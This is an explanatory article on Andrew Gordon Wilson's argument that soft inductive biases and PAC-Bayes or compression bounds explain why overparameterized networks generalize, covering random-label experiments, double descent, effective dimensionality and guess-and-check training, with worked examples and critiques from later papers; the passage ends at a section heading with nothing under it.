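# Andrew Gordon Wilson's argument that deep learning is not so mysterious: soft inductive biases and generalization

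## The overfitting puzzle and Wilson's answer

Generalization is how well a trained machine learning model does on new data from the same source as its training data. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Training error is the share of those examples that the model still gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. A model with no training error can still have a very high test error. Such a model has overfitted, meaning that it has matched the accidents of its training examples, such as a mislabelled photo or a faulty measurement, along with the pattern behind them.

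Statistics courses explain overfitting through the bias-variance trade-off. If a model is fitted separately to many training sets drawn from the same source, bias is the gap between the average fit and the truth, and variance is how widely the fits scatter around their average. A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias and low variance, while a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points tends to have low bias and high variance. Both add to the expected test error, so as a model grows, its test error should fall and then rise in a U shape. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman accordingly warn in their standard textbook that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

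Neural networks routinely reach zero training error and still generalize well. Many researchers treat this as a mystery unique to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argues that it is neither mysterious nor unique to deep learning. He published the position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025.

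The dispute concerns three phenomena. The first is the success of overparameterized models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples. The second is benign overfitting, which Wilson defines as the ability to fit noise perfectly while still generalizing well on structured data. The third is double descent, in which a model's test error falls as the model grows, rises near the size at which it first fits every training example exactly (the point of interpolation), and then falls again. Under the U-shaped curve, the error would keep rising.

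### Measuring what a model could fit

Learning theory makes the textbook warning about overfitting more exact by measuring how much a model's hypothesis space, the set of all functions it can represent, could fit.

The VC dimension is the largest number d for which the model can produce every one of the 2^d possible yes/no labellings of some set of d points. A straight boundary in the plane manages this for three points and never for four. Rademacher complexity replaces "every labelling" with coin flips. Give each of n training inputs a random label σ of +1 or −1, find the function in the space that agrees best with the flips, and average that agreement over many rounds of flipping:

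$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \underset{\text{coin flips } \sigma}{\text{average}} \; \max_{h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \sigma_2 h(x_2) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

Each measure gives an upper bound on true error that holds with high probability. The Rademacher bound is the training error plus twice the Rademacher complexity plus a small constant. The VC bound is the training error plus a term that grows like √(d log n / n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. A model that can match any set of coin flips has a Rademacher complexity of 1, so its Rademacher bound allows any error rate. The VC bound also allows any error rate once d reaches n.

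So both measures penalize a model for functions it could have learned, whether or not it learned them. In *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a history of the episode posted on the Alignment Forum in April 2026, LawrenceC points out that if the VC results for networks are roughly tight, a network of even 100,000 parameters should be useless outside its training set. Yet by 2016, networks with tens of millions of parameters were already winning image-recognition contests. Researchers hoped that a better measure would show these networks to be simple after all.

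### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made that hope much harder to hold. They took the 50,000 small training images in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A truck might now be labeled "frog", and no pattern linked the images to their labels. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the training settings.

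A small version of the Inception image network, with 1,649,402 parameters (about 33 per training image), still reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and got 85.75% of the test images right. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without being tuned for the task.

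The architecture, number of parameters and training algorithm were the same in both runs of the experiment, yet the gap between training and test performance grew from 14 points to 90. Any quantity that depends only on the architecture and the algorithm has the same value in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. This rules out VC dimension and Rademacher complexity as explanations. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output changes when a single example changes, because it does not depend on the labels either.

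Zhang and colleagues also showed that regularization, the extra terms and tricks that engineers add to discourage overfitting, doesn't fully explain why the networks generalized. The 85.75% test accuracy was achieved without it, and turning on two of the usual methods raised the figure only to 89.05%. Nor is it enough to say that training finds a simple solution, if simple means having small weights. In a linear model of handwritten digits, a change of preprocessing halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the size of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. They concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure by which these enormous models are simple.

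Five years later, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues still held this position in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). They added that any proposed explanation must give different results for natural and random labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) credits the 2016 experiment with setting off a large research effort, but finds that the effort had not produced a satisfactory explanation.

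### Wilson's thesis

Wilson accepts the experiment's results but rejects the lesson drawn from them, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." He argues that these phenomena also occur in models other than neural networks, including some very simple ones, that they can be understood intuitively, and that decades-old theory, namely PAC-Bayes and countable hypothesis bounds, describes them formally. These bounds depend on how likely the chosen function was in advance, not on how many functions were available.

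Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, or that he is the first to reproduce any of its phenomena in other kinds of models. The paper is not a survey and does not try to settle who explained what first. A closing section lists what does set neural networks apart, including their ability to learn their own measure of similarity between inputs and the way one architecture now works across images, text and tables.

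The historical complaint has some merit. David MacKay wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Physicists described double descent in 1989, three decades before it became a deep-learning topic, and the 2019 paper that made it famous showed it in random forests too. The 2016 paper itself reports that a kernel method, a much older kind of model that predicts from similarities between examples, fits the CIFAR-10 training labels exactly with no regularization and gets 46% test error, against 90% for guessing. Wilson takes this result as a sign that neural networks are ordinary, whereas Zhang and colleagues took it as a sign that linear models were puzzling as well.

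### Restriction biases and soft biases

The intuitive part of Wilson's argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of inductive bias. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others for reasons other than their fit to the data. (It is unrelated to the "bias" in the bias-variance trade-off.) A restriction bias rules some solutions out, whereas a soft inductive bias ranks solutions without ruling any out.

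Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, are the usual example of restriction. In a fully connected network, every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A convolutional network removes most of these connections, so that each unit sees only a small patch of the image, and forces the units to share the same weights across patches. As a result, when the image shifts, the network's internal response shifts with it, whatever values the remaining parameters take. This property is called translation equivariance.

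To soften the constraint one could keep the full network and add a penalty on every weight that a convolutional network lacks, and on every difference between weights that it would share. The data can then override the constraint at a price. A more practical version comes from Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, who add an unconstrained pathway to each constrained layer. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. Each layer is the sum of a part that obeys the symmetry and a part that need not, and training adds the penalty

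$$\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{2\sigma_1^2} + \frac{\|W_2\|^2}{2\sigma_2^2}$$

together with matching terms for the layer's offsets. Here W₁ holds the weights of the symmetric part and W₂ those of the free part. With σ₂ much smaller than σ₁, a unit of free weight costs far more than a unit of symmetric weight, so the free part stays near zero unless the data call for it.

By Wilson's account, the soft version often did as well as the hard one where the symmetry was exact, and much better where it was approximate or absent. He concludes that restriction biases are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, which goes a little far. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a network with built-in rotation symmetry to an unconstrained one. Training the unconstrained network on rotated copies of the data closed the gap in task performance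 but never produced exact symmetry. When the training rotations covered only part of the range, making the network bigger closed neither the performance gap nor the symmetry gap. The same paper calls the residual pathway prior "a tunable dial, not a free lunch." There is still a reason to build in a symmetry if it is known to be exact and the model will face cases far from its training data.

### A polynomial with a preference

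Wilson's running example is a polynomial of high degree, with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The first term measures how poorly the model fits the data. The second penalizes each coefficient w_j, and each step up in power multiplies the weight of the penalty by γ. The model can still use high powers, but the penalty on their coefficients is heavy.

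A case small enough to do by hand shows what this buys. Take a cubic, with four coefficients, and three data points on the line y = x, at x = −1, 0 and 1. The model is overparameterized in miniature. The point at 0 forces the constant term to be 0; the other two force the x² coefficient to be 0 and the remaining two coefficients to add up to 1. So every exact fit has the form

$$f(x) = a\,x + (1-a)\,x^3$$

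where a can be any number whatever. Setting a = 1 gives the true line. Setting a = −50 gives a curve that passes through all three points and predicts about −18.6 at x = 0.5, where the truth is 0.5. The training data cannot tell these apart. The penalty can: among exact fits it equals γa² + γ³(1−a)², which is smallest at a = γ²/(1+γ²).

| γ | a | Prediction at x = 0.5 (truth 0.5) | Prediction at x = 2 (truth 2) |
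|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.425 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.496 | 2.06 |

All three rows have zero training error and the same hypothesis space, and so the same VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. They differ only in the preference, which determines whether the model generalizes. The cubic could also have fitted any other three labels at those points, which is a small example of the random-label result.

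Wilson writes that the model will choose the straight line because the line incurs the lowest penalty. This is not quite right with a squared penalty. At γ = 2, the line has a penalty of 2 and the fit with a = 0.8 has a penalty of 1.6, because a small cubic term adds very little penalty while noticeably reducing the penalty on the linear term. The fit approaches the line as γ grows but never reaches it, and Wilson's argument still holds with this correction. A penalty on absolute values instead of squares would select the line exactly.

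The row for γ = 1 shows the ordinary penalty, which treats all coefficients alike and does badly. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook reports that Bayesian model selection favours polynomials of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this result to a prior that, like γ = 1, treats low and high powers alike. With a better prior, the same procedure could have favoured a polynomial of any degree.

If the true function were y = x³, which passes through the same three points, the right answer at 0.5 would be 0.125, and the strongest preference, γ = 10, would give the worst prediction in the table. A soft bias helps only when it favors functions close to the true one. But data can correct a soft bias, whereas a model restricted to straight lines stays wrong however much data it gets. Here, a fourth data point at x = 0.5 would make the fitted cubic exactly x³, whatever γ is. Wilson runs a larger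 version, comparing polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalized one of degree 15 on three problems of varying complexity. The penalized polynomial matches or beats the others at every training set size.

### The Gaussian process and the altered labels

Wilson also relies on an earlier experiment with Gaussian processes, which is closer to learning from photographs than fitting polynomials on a line is. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The common RBF (or Gaussian) kernel favors similar outputs for nearby inputs, so smooth functions are likely even without any data. Jagged functions are unlikely but never impossible, so this preference is a purely soft bias.

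In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, Wilson and Izmailov (2020) trained one on CIFAR-10 with random labels and with true labels. The resulting accuracies, in percent, are listed below next to those that Zhang and colleagues got from neural networks without regularization.

| Model | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
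|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Gaussian process | 72.8 | 54.3 | 100 | 10.4 |

A model that is not a neural network can thus memorize random labels completely and still do far better than chance when trained on true ones. It got 45.7% of test images wrong after training on true labels and 89.6% wrong after training on random ones. This refutes the claim that only neural networks behave this way.

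The match is looser than Wilson's phrase "exactly reproduce" suggests. On the true labels, the Gaussian process misclassified 27.2% of the training images, so it did not reproduce the interpolation that was half of the puzzle. To save computation, Wilson and Izmailov built it from ten separate one-class-against-the-rest models, each trained on 15,000 images. Its test accuracy of 54% matches that of a plain fully connected network but is some 31 points below that of the convolutional one. A general preference for smooth functions accounts for that 54%, and the further gain comes from convolution, which supplies a preference much better suited to images.

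Wilson and Izmailov also varied the share of altered labels in a version with only two of the ten classes. As the share rose, there was a fall in the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model, before seeing any data, would have generated those labels. The marginal likelihood therefore distinguishes real labels from random ones, as the 2021 test requires.

### Benign or merely tempered

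One objection to the word "benign" is that overfitting can also do harm. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies overfitting by what happens to test error when a model interpolates noisy data and the amount of data grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if test error approaches the best that any method could achieve, and catastrophic if test error grows without bound or, in classification, rises to the error rate of random guessing. It is tempered if test error settles between these two extremes.

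Neural networks trained to interpolation showed tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained large image networks to tell animals from vehicles, with a known fraction of the training labels flipped. Test error rose with the fraction of flipped labels, and the excess error persisted as the training set grew. Networks that stopped training before they had fitted the noise came close to benign.

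Their analysis of kernel regression is more awkward for Wilson because it concerns the Gaussian kernel. The more steeply a kernel discounts complicated functions, the more damage interpolating noise does. When the discount follows a power law with exponent α, squared error settles at α times the noise level, where 1 times is the best possible. The Gaussian kernel's discount is steeper than any power law, which makes exact interpolation catastrophic. So a strong preference for smoothness, which improved the polynomial's predictions on clean data, makes predictions worse on noisy data if the model must still fit every point exactly. A smooth curve can't confine the effect of a bad label to that point. In the cubic example, shifting the label at x = 0 from 0 to 0.3 moves the prediction at x = 0.5 by 0.225 for every value of γ.

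The result does not contradict the CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a finite set of high-dimensional images and a different fitting procedure. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the Gaussian kernel's error rose sharply later when the dimension was higher. A long-established remedy is a fixed allowance for noise, so that the model need not pass through every data point. This makes kernel regression benign, and Gaussian processes normally include it.

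Wilson does not cite this work in his paper, though he thanks two of its authors, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran, for discussions. He reports that with a mix of true and altered labels, generalization is reasonable and "steadily degrades" as the altered share rises, which is the tempered pattern at a single training-set size. So there is little disagreement on the facts. Wilson's definition of benign overfitting requires only that a model be able to fit noise and also do well on structured data, and a tempered network meets it. But results at one size don't show whether more data would prevent this degradation, and for interpolating networks the evidence is that it does not. A soft preference for simplicity explains why fitting noise does limited harm to these networks, but it does not eliminate that harm.

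## Where the preference for simple solutions comes from

The penalized polynomial favours low powers because its designer put that preference into the loss. A neural network's loss has no comparable term, yet the small Inception network generalized well without regularization. If a soft bias explains that result, it must come from something other than the loss. Wilson argues that extra parameters make a network more flexible and also strengthen its bias towards simple solutions, so much that a large trained network compresses into less memory than a small one.

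Wilson explains the preference geometrically. Each setting of the parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and the training loss is the height of the ground at that point. A solution is flat if the loss rises little in most directions around it. Flat solutions compress well because small errors in the stored parameters barely raise the loss. As a network grows past the point of interpolation, Wilson argues, flat solutions fill a growing share of the space, so training finds them more easily. He offers this as a clue, but says that why larger models have a stronger bias toward simple solutions is still "a fascinating open question".

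### Counting the directions that matter

The usual measure of flatness starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues λ give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Effective dimensionality adds them up in a way that counts only the steep ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

The constant α sets what counts as steep. An eigenvalue far above α adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one far below it adds nearly 0. With eigenvalues of 100, 10 and 0.01 and α = 1, the total is 1.9, so the data determine only about two directions even though the model has three parameters.

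Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, showed that the flat directions matter little in a network with 2,181 parameters, trained on 1,000 points in the plane. Moving the trained parameters a distance of about 10 along the 500 flattest directions did not change how the network labelled any of the points, while moving them 0.1 along the three steepest directions substantially changed its decision boundary.

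In their main experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, at many widths on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. As width grew, the test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once the training loss was near zero, effective dimensionality fell along with the test loss, even though they computed it from the training data alone. The widest networks had the most parameters, but the training data determined the fewest directions in their parameter space. Parameter count alone was a poor guide to test loss. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had high effective dimensionality and high test loss, while deeper networks were lower on both.

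This evidence has limits. With clean labels, double descent appeared in the test loss but not in the test error, and Maddox and colleagues had to corrupt 20% of the labels to produce it in the test error. The Hessian also changes when the same function is written with differently scaled parameters, so the measure can only compare models built the same way. Finally, a correlation between flatness and test loss does not explain why training reached a flat region.

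### Double descent in a linear model

Wilson says the same explanation covers linear models and networks, and the linear case is simple enough to check. Suppose the rows of a matrix X are n data points with d features each, and we want to find weights w that satisfy Xw = y.

With fewer features than data points, an exact fit is usually impossible, and least squares picks the w with the smallest squared error. Each added feature lets the fit follow the labels more closely, noise included. At d = n exactly one w fits everything, and it has to reproduce the noise at any cost. Some combinations of the data points barely register in the features, so matching the noise along them takes enormous weights, which ruin the predictions elsewhere. Past d = n there are infinitely many exact fits. The standard choice is the one with the smallest weights overall, the minimum-norm solution:

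$$w = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$$

Wilson gives the textbook formula (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy here, but XᵀX has no inverse when d exceeds n. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) gives the version above. Adding features creates more ways to fit the same labels, so the smallest weights that fit them shrink.

If the features are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the damage has an exact formula. Label noise of variance 1 adds d/(n−d−1) to the expected squared test error when d is below n−1, and n/(d−n−1) when d is above n+1. For 200 data points:

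| Features | Error added by label noise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 |
| 180 | 9.5 |
| 198 | 198 |
| 202 | 200 |
| 220 | 10.5 |
| 400 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 |

Besides this error from noise, the minimum-norm solution also has error from losing part of the signal. If the true weights are spread evenly over the features, the solution recovers on average a fraction n/d of their squared size, or a tenth with 2,000 features. For a huge linear model to predict well, the signal has to lie mostly along the directions in which the features vary most.

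The linear demonstration by Maddox and colleagues, which Wilson repeats, gets around this in an odd way. It has 200 data points and 20 features that are noisy copies of the target, and every further feature is pure noise. Wilson's description mentions only the informative features, so a reader could easily suppose that each new parameter adds some information, but none does after the twentieth. Features 21 to 200 raise the test error, and the ones after that lower it.

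The late noise features can lower the error because a large block of m of them adds roughly m times the identity matrix to XXᵀ. The minimum-norm fit then treats the 20 useful features much as ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights) would with a penalty of strength m. The noise features therefore act as a regularizer. With enough of them, the penalty shrinks every prediction towards zero and the error rises again. The example shows that useless parameters can make a model generalize better than it did at its worst, but it is a weak analogy for a widening ResNet, whose extra units learn features from the data.

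### Whether the U-shaped curve ever failed

Curth and colleagues accept that raw parameter counts mislead, but draw a different lesson from Wilson's. They reran the non-neural experiments from the 2019 paper that made double descent famous. In that paper's tree experiment, the model grew by adding leaves to a single decision tree until the tree could take no more, and then by averaging more and more trees. When they varied each number separately, error followed an ordinary U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves grew, and only fell as the number of trees grew. The second descent began where the original experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. This somewhat weakens random forests as an example for Wilson, since the famous curve joins the results of two different experiments.

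The switch is harder to see in linear regression. The minimum-norm fit is equivalent to ordinary least squares on n composite features, which are built from the d raw features without using the labels. Once d exceeds n, the number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and additional raw features only improve the composites. Here too, Curth and colleagues could move the peak, and even produce several peaks, by changing the order in which the number of fitted coefficients and the number of additional raw features grew.

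They then propose their own count of effective parameters. A linear model's prediction at a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels. They square those weights, add them up, average over the test inputs and multiply by n. In the Gaussian example above, this gives 200 times the figure in the table, or about 201 at 400 features and 22 at 2,000. When they plot test error against this count, the curves in all three of their cases (trees, boosting and linear regression) return to a U shape. They did not include neural networks in the study.

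Curth and colleagues also say that effective dimensionality, the measure Maddox and colleagues used, cannot explain double descent in linear regression because it does not fall past d = n. Maddox and colleagues plot it falling, but the algebra supports Curth and colleagues. XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and a new feature with values z adds zzᵀ to XXᵀ, which cannot lower any eigenvalue. Adding features can therefore only raise effective dimensionality towards n, unless something else changes as the model grows, such as α or the scale of the features.

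In the linear model, the preference for the minimum-norm solution comes from the optimizer. Flatness cannot explain it, because the Hessian of the squared loss is XᵀX, up to a constant, at every value of w, so all exact fits are equally flat. When gradient descent starts from w = 0, each step adds some combination of the data points to w, and the only exact fit of that form is the minimum-norm one. Drawing w at random from a Gaussian and keeping the draws that fit instead gives the minimum-norm solution plus random weights in all the directions that the data leave free.

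### Guess and check

Wilson writes that the biases of stochastic optimizers can improve a neural network's generalization but are not necessary for it. He bases this on the volume hypothesis, the hypothesis that parameter settings that fit the data and generalize well occupy far more volume than those that fit the data and generalize badly. If this hypothesis holds, an optimizer would have to be "actively adversarial" to find a bad solution.

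Wilson cites two experiments. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, trained large residual networks nearly as well as the usual method of using small random batches. This is evidence that random batches don't cause the preference for simple solutions, but it doesn't rule out gradient descent itself. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with guess and check. They drew all the parameters at random, checked whether the network fit the training data, and repeated this until one did. They reported that these networks generalized about as well as networks trained with gradient descent, and that guess and check gave better results as the networks got wider.

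Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein disputed this in 2024, and Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) summarize the exchange in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the earlier protocol. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks, because extra width helped gradient descent but not guess and check. They also found that extra depth made both worse, but cautioned that this result might be an artefact.

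Alexander and colleagues turned to a problem where they could prove results. The task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. The model is a product of d weight matrices of width k, with an optional nonlinear function between them. They test how closely the learned matrix matches the hidden one on everything the measurements did not capture.

Their width theorem assumes a nonlinearity that is antisymmetric (such as tanh, or none at all) and random weights that are symmetric around zero and scaled down as the width k grows. As k increases, the chance that a guess-and-check solution generalizes approaches the chance for a random draw that ignores the training data. For Gaussian weights, the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. In a very wide product, the entries of the resulting matrix behave like independent random numbers,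 so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. For a two-layer linear version, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small random weights does generalize. Together, the two results give a case in which gradient descent is provably necessary.

Greater depth, by contrast, makes guess and check more likely to succeed. With no nonlinearity, normalized Gaussian weights, suitable measurements and a hidden matrix of rank one, the chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/d as the depth d grows. A long product of random matrices is nearly always close to rank one, so the random draws have a soft bias of the sort Wilson describes, which helps here because the hidden matrix also has rank one. Experiments on 5-by-5 matrices with 15 measurements matched both theorems, and the pattern also held for Leaky ReLU, which is not antisymmetric. With plain ReLU, the most common nonlinearity,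 which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, guess and check needed too many draws to finish, even at this size.

ReLU networks are the subject of the strongest result in Wilson's favour. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights all lie between −M and M, drawn uniformly from the settings that fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. They assume that some much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. The probability that the random network is wrong on a new example, by more than the tolerance, is then at most of order

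$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Take W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 2. The numerator is 200,000, while the network has about nine million weights.

The proof builds the small network inside the large one. It sets the biases of the spare units so low that they always output zero. The weights leading out of those units can then take any value, and they make up most of the weights in a wide network. So one good small network corresponds to an enormous volume of good weight settings for the large one. A bad network can fit all n examples only by chance, and the probability of that falls exponentially with n.

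The theorem still bounds the random network's error when a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt and the network has to fit those too. The bound is then of order Wε. This resembles the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues observed, but the guarantee is loose, because at a width W of 100 with 1% of labels corrupt, Wε is already 1.

The theorems of Alexander and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang are compatible. A low bias can switch off a ReLU unit but not an antisymmetric one, and the matrix model has no biases anyway. The tests also differ, since Madhow and Wang draw test examples from the same source as the training data and need many more examples than wdWD, while Alexander and colleagues fix a small set of measurements, let the width grow, and examine directions that no measurement touched. With n fixed and W growing, the ReLU bound eventually gives no guarantee either.

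The results on width, however, tend to count against Wilson. His account requires larger networks to have a *stronger* preference for simple solutions because of volume alone. In the matrix theorem, random solutions get worse with width. Peleg and Hein found no improvement from width, and even Madhow and Wang's bound loosens as W grows. Only the contested experiments of Chiang and colleagues show random solutions improving. The weaker claim, that random solutions can generalize without any help from gradient descent, is much better supported.

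### What the architecture supplies and what training does with it

On a small enough problem, one can sample random networks and measure directly which functions they produce most often. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025) for functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. They drew the parameters of a ten-layer tanh network at random 100 million times, recorded how often each function came up, and estimated its complexity with a standard compression method.

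The number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a learner with no bias almost always finds a complicated one. When a network's random weights had a small spread, the probability of a given function roughly halved with each extra bit, which cancelled that growth. When the spread was eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than average, but this weaker bias was not enough to cancel the growth. Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 strings, using a variant of gradient descent. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors on the other 64 strings, so gradient descent could not make up for the weaker bias.

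This supports Wilson's view that much of the bias is present before training starts. But the bias depends on the scale of the random weights as well as on the architecture, so "volume" means little unless one specifies how the parameters are drawn. In ReLU networks, however, the bias hardly changed with that scale.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the same scale in a setting closer to practice, ResNets on CIFAR-10. They trained a nine-layer ResNet by ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap. Under the same settings, Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts its step size for each parameter, cut the gap from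 26.5 points to 4.3. Well-tuned stochastic gradient descent, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmented data, removed the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

The low-learning-rate runs used a standard architecture and a standard optimizer, with nothing adversarial in the setup. They fitted the training data, but at the larger scales they ended up with much worse solutions than the same network can reach. An accuracy of 58.6% is still far above the 10% expected from guessing, so some bias towards sensible functions remained even there. Whether the result counts against Wilson depends on how much his phrase "respectable generalization" covers. Practitioners care mostly about the 36 points between 58.6% and 94.2%, and this evidence suggests that the training recipe determines whether a network gains them.

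*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to quantify training's contribution. A training procedure may stop where the loss still has a slope, or take steps that depart from the slope. The method uses the observed gradients to fit a penalty that, added to the loss, would account for the difference. It recovered penalties that the researchers had added themselves, as well as the quadratic penalty on the weights that theory predicts for stopping gradient descent early. They also used it to estimate the similar effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Attributing a penalty to one ingredient requires training without that ingredient, which is easy for dropout but much harder for the architecture.

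## Whether the classical bounds explain generalization

The formal half of Wilson's case relies on guarantees that anyone can compute for a trained network, whichever optimizer produced it, so it does not depend on how training finds simple solutions. Wilson complains that the 2021 retrospective by Zhang and colleagues has only one sentence on PAC-Bayes, a family of such guarantees.

### The countable hypothesis bound

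Computers store weights with finite precision, so one could in principle list every function, or hypothesis, in a network's hypothesis space. Before seeing any training data, give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 1 and the n training examples are independent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

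$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where R is the true error and R̂ the training error.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a hypothesis chosen in advance exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). But training picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover all hypotheses at once. The proof therefore allows each hypothesis h its own probability of failure, P(h)δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives the square root above. The probability that at least one hypothesis fails is at most the sum of these allowances, which is at most δ.

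Unlike the VC and Rademacher bounds, this one has no penalty for a large hypothesis space. It holds even if the prior is wrong or training doesn't use it, though a badly chosen prior makes the bound looser.

Because the weight enters through its logarithm, choosing from a very large set of models can loosen the bound only slightly. If someone picks the best of 100 million equally weighted models using 20,000 validation examples, the formula gives a gap between validation error and true error of no more than 2.4 percentage points, at 99% confidence. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which Wilson co-wrote, uses this case, with a looser figure of 3.4, to explain why researchers have not badly overfitted the public test sets they compete on.

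### From file size to guarantee

To apply the bound to a network, Wilson needs a prior that favours simple functions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h, and the Solomonoff prior gives h a weight P(h) of about 2^(−K(h)). Nobody can compute K(h) in general, but any compressed file that reproduces the network gives an upper limit on it. If the file takes C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. C doesn't include the architecture or the code that loads the file, which are taken as given.

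The table applies this to 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, at 95% confidence.

| What the file holds | Bits | Largest gap between training and true error |
|---|---|---|
| A network compressed to one kilobyte | 8,000 | 0.24 |
| A network compressed to 18 kilobytes | 144,000 | 1.0 |
| Memorized random ten-class labels | 166,000 | 1.07 |
| The small Inception network, uncompressed at 32 bits per parameter | 52.8 million | 19 |

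A gap of 1 or more makes the bound vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Each random ten-class label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits. A network that fits them all cannot be compressed to much less than that, because anyone with the network and the images could recover the labels. Networks trained on real labels may compress much further. The bound can therefore be different for real and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues asked of any good measure.

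Half of that result follows from arithmetic, though, because no network could have memorized random labels and still compressed well. The open question is whether networks trained on real labels compress far enough. Wilson calls it straightforward to train a model, measure its file size and substitute that into the formula. But the small Inception network in the last row has to be compressed to less than a tenth of a bit per parameter before the formula gives any information about it.

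PAC-Bayes extends the bound from one hypothesis to a probability distribution Q over many. It bounds the average error of hypotheses drawn from Q, and replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from the prior. Suppose Q is the prior restricted to a region of good parameter settings that holds a fraction 2^(−1,000) of the prior's total probability. The divergence is then 1,000 bits, even if specifying one setting within the region would take millions. Larger regions of good solutions therefore have tighter bounds, which connects PAC-Bayes to the volume hypothesis. Some critics object that PAC-Bayes covers only networks with random weights. Wilson answers that Q can put all its probability on one network, which nearly recovers the original bound.

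### What the bounds guarantee for real networks

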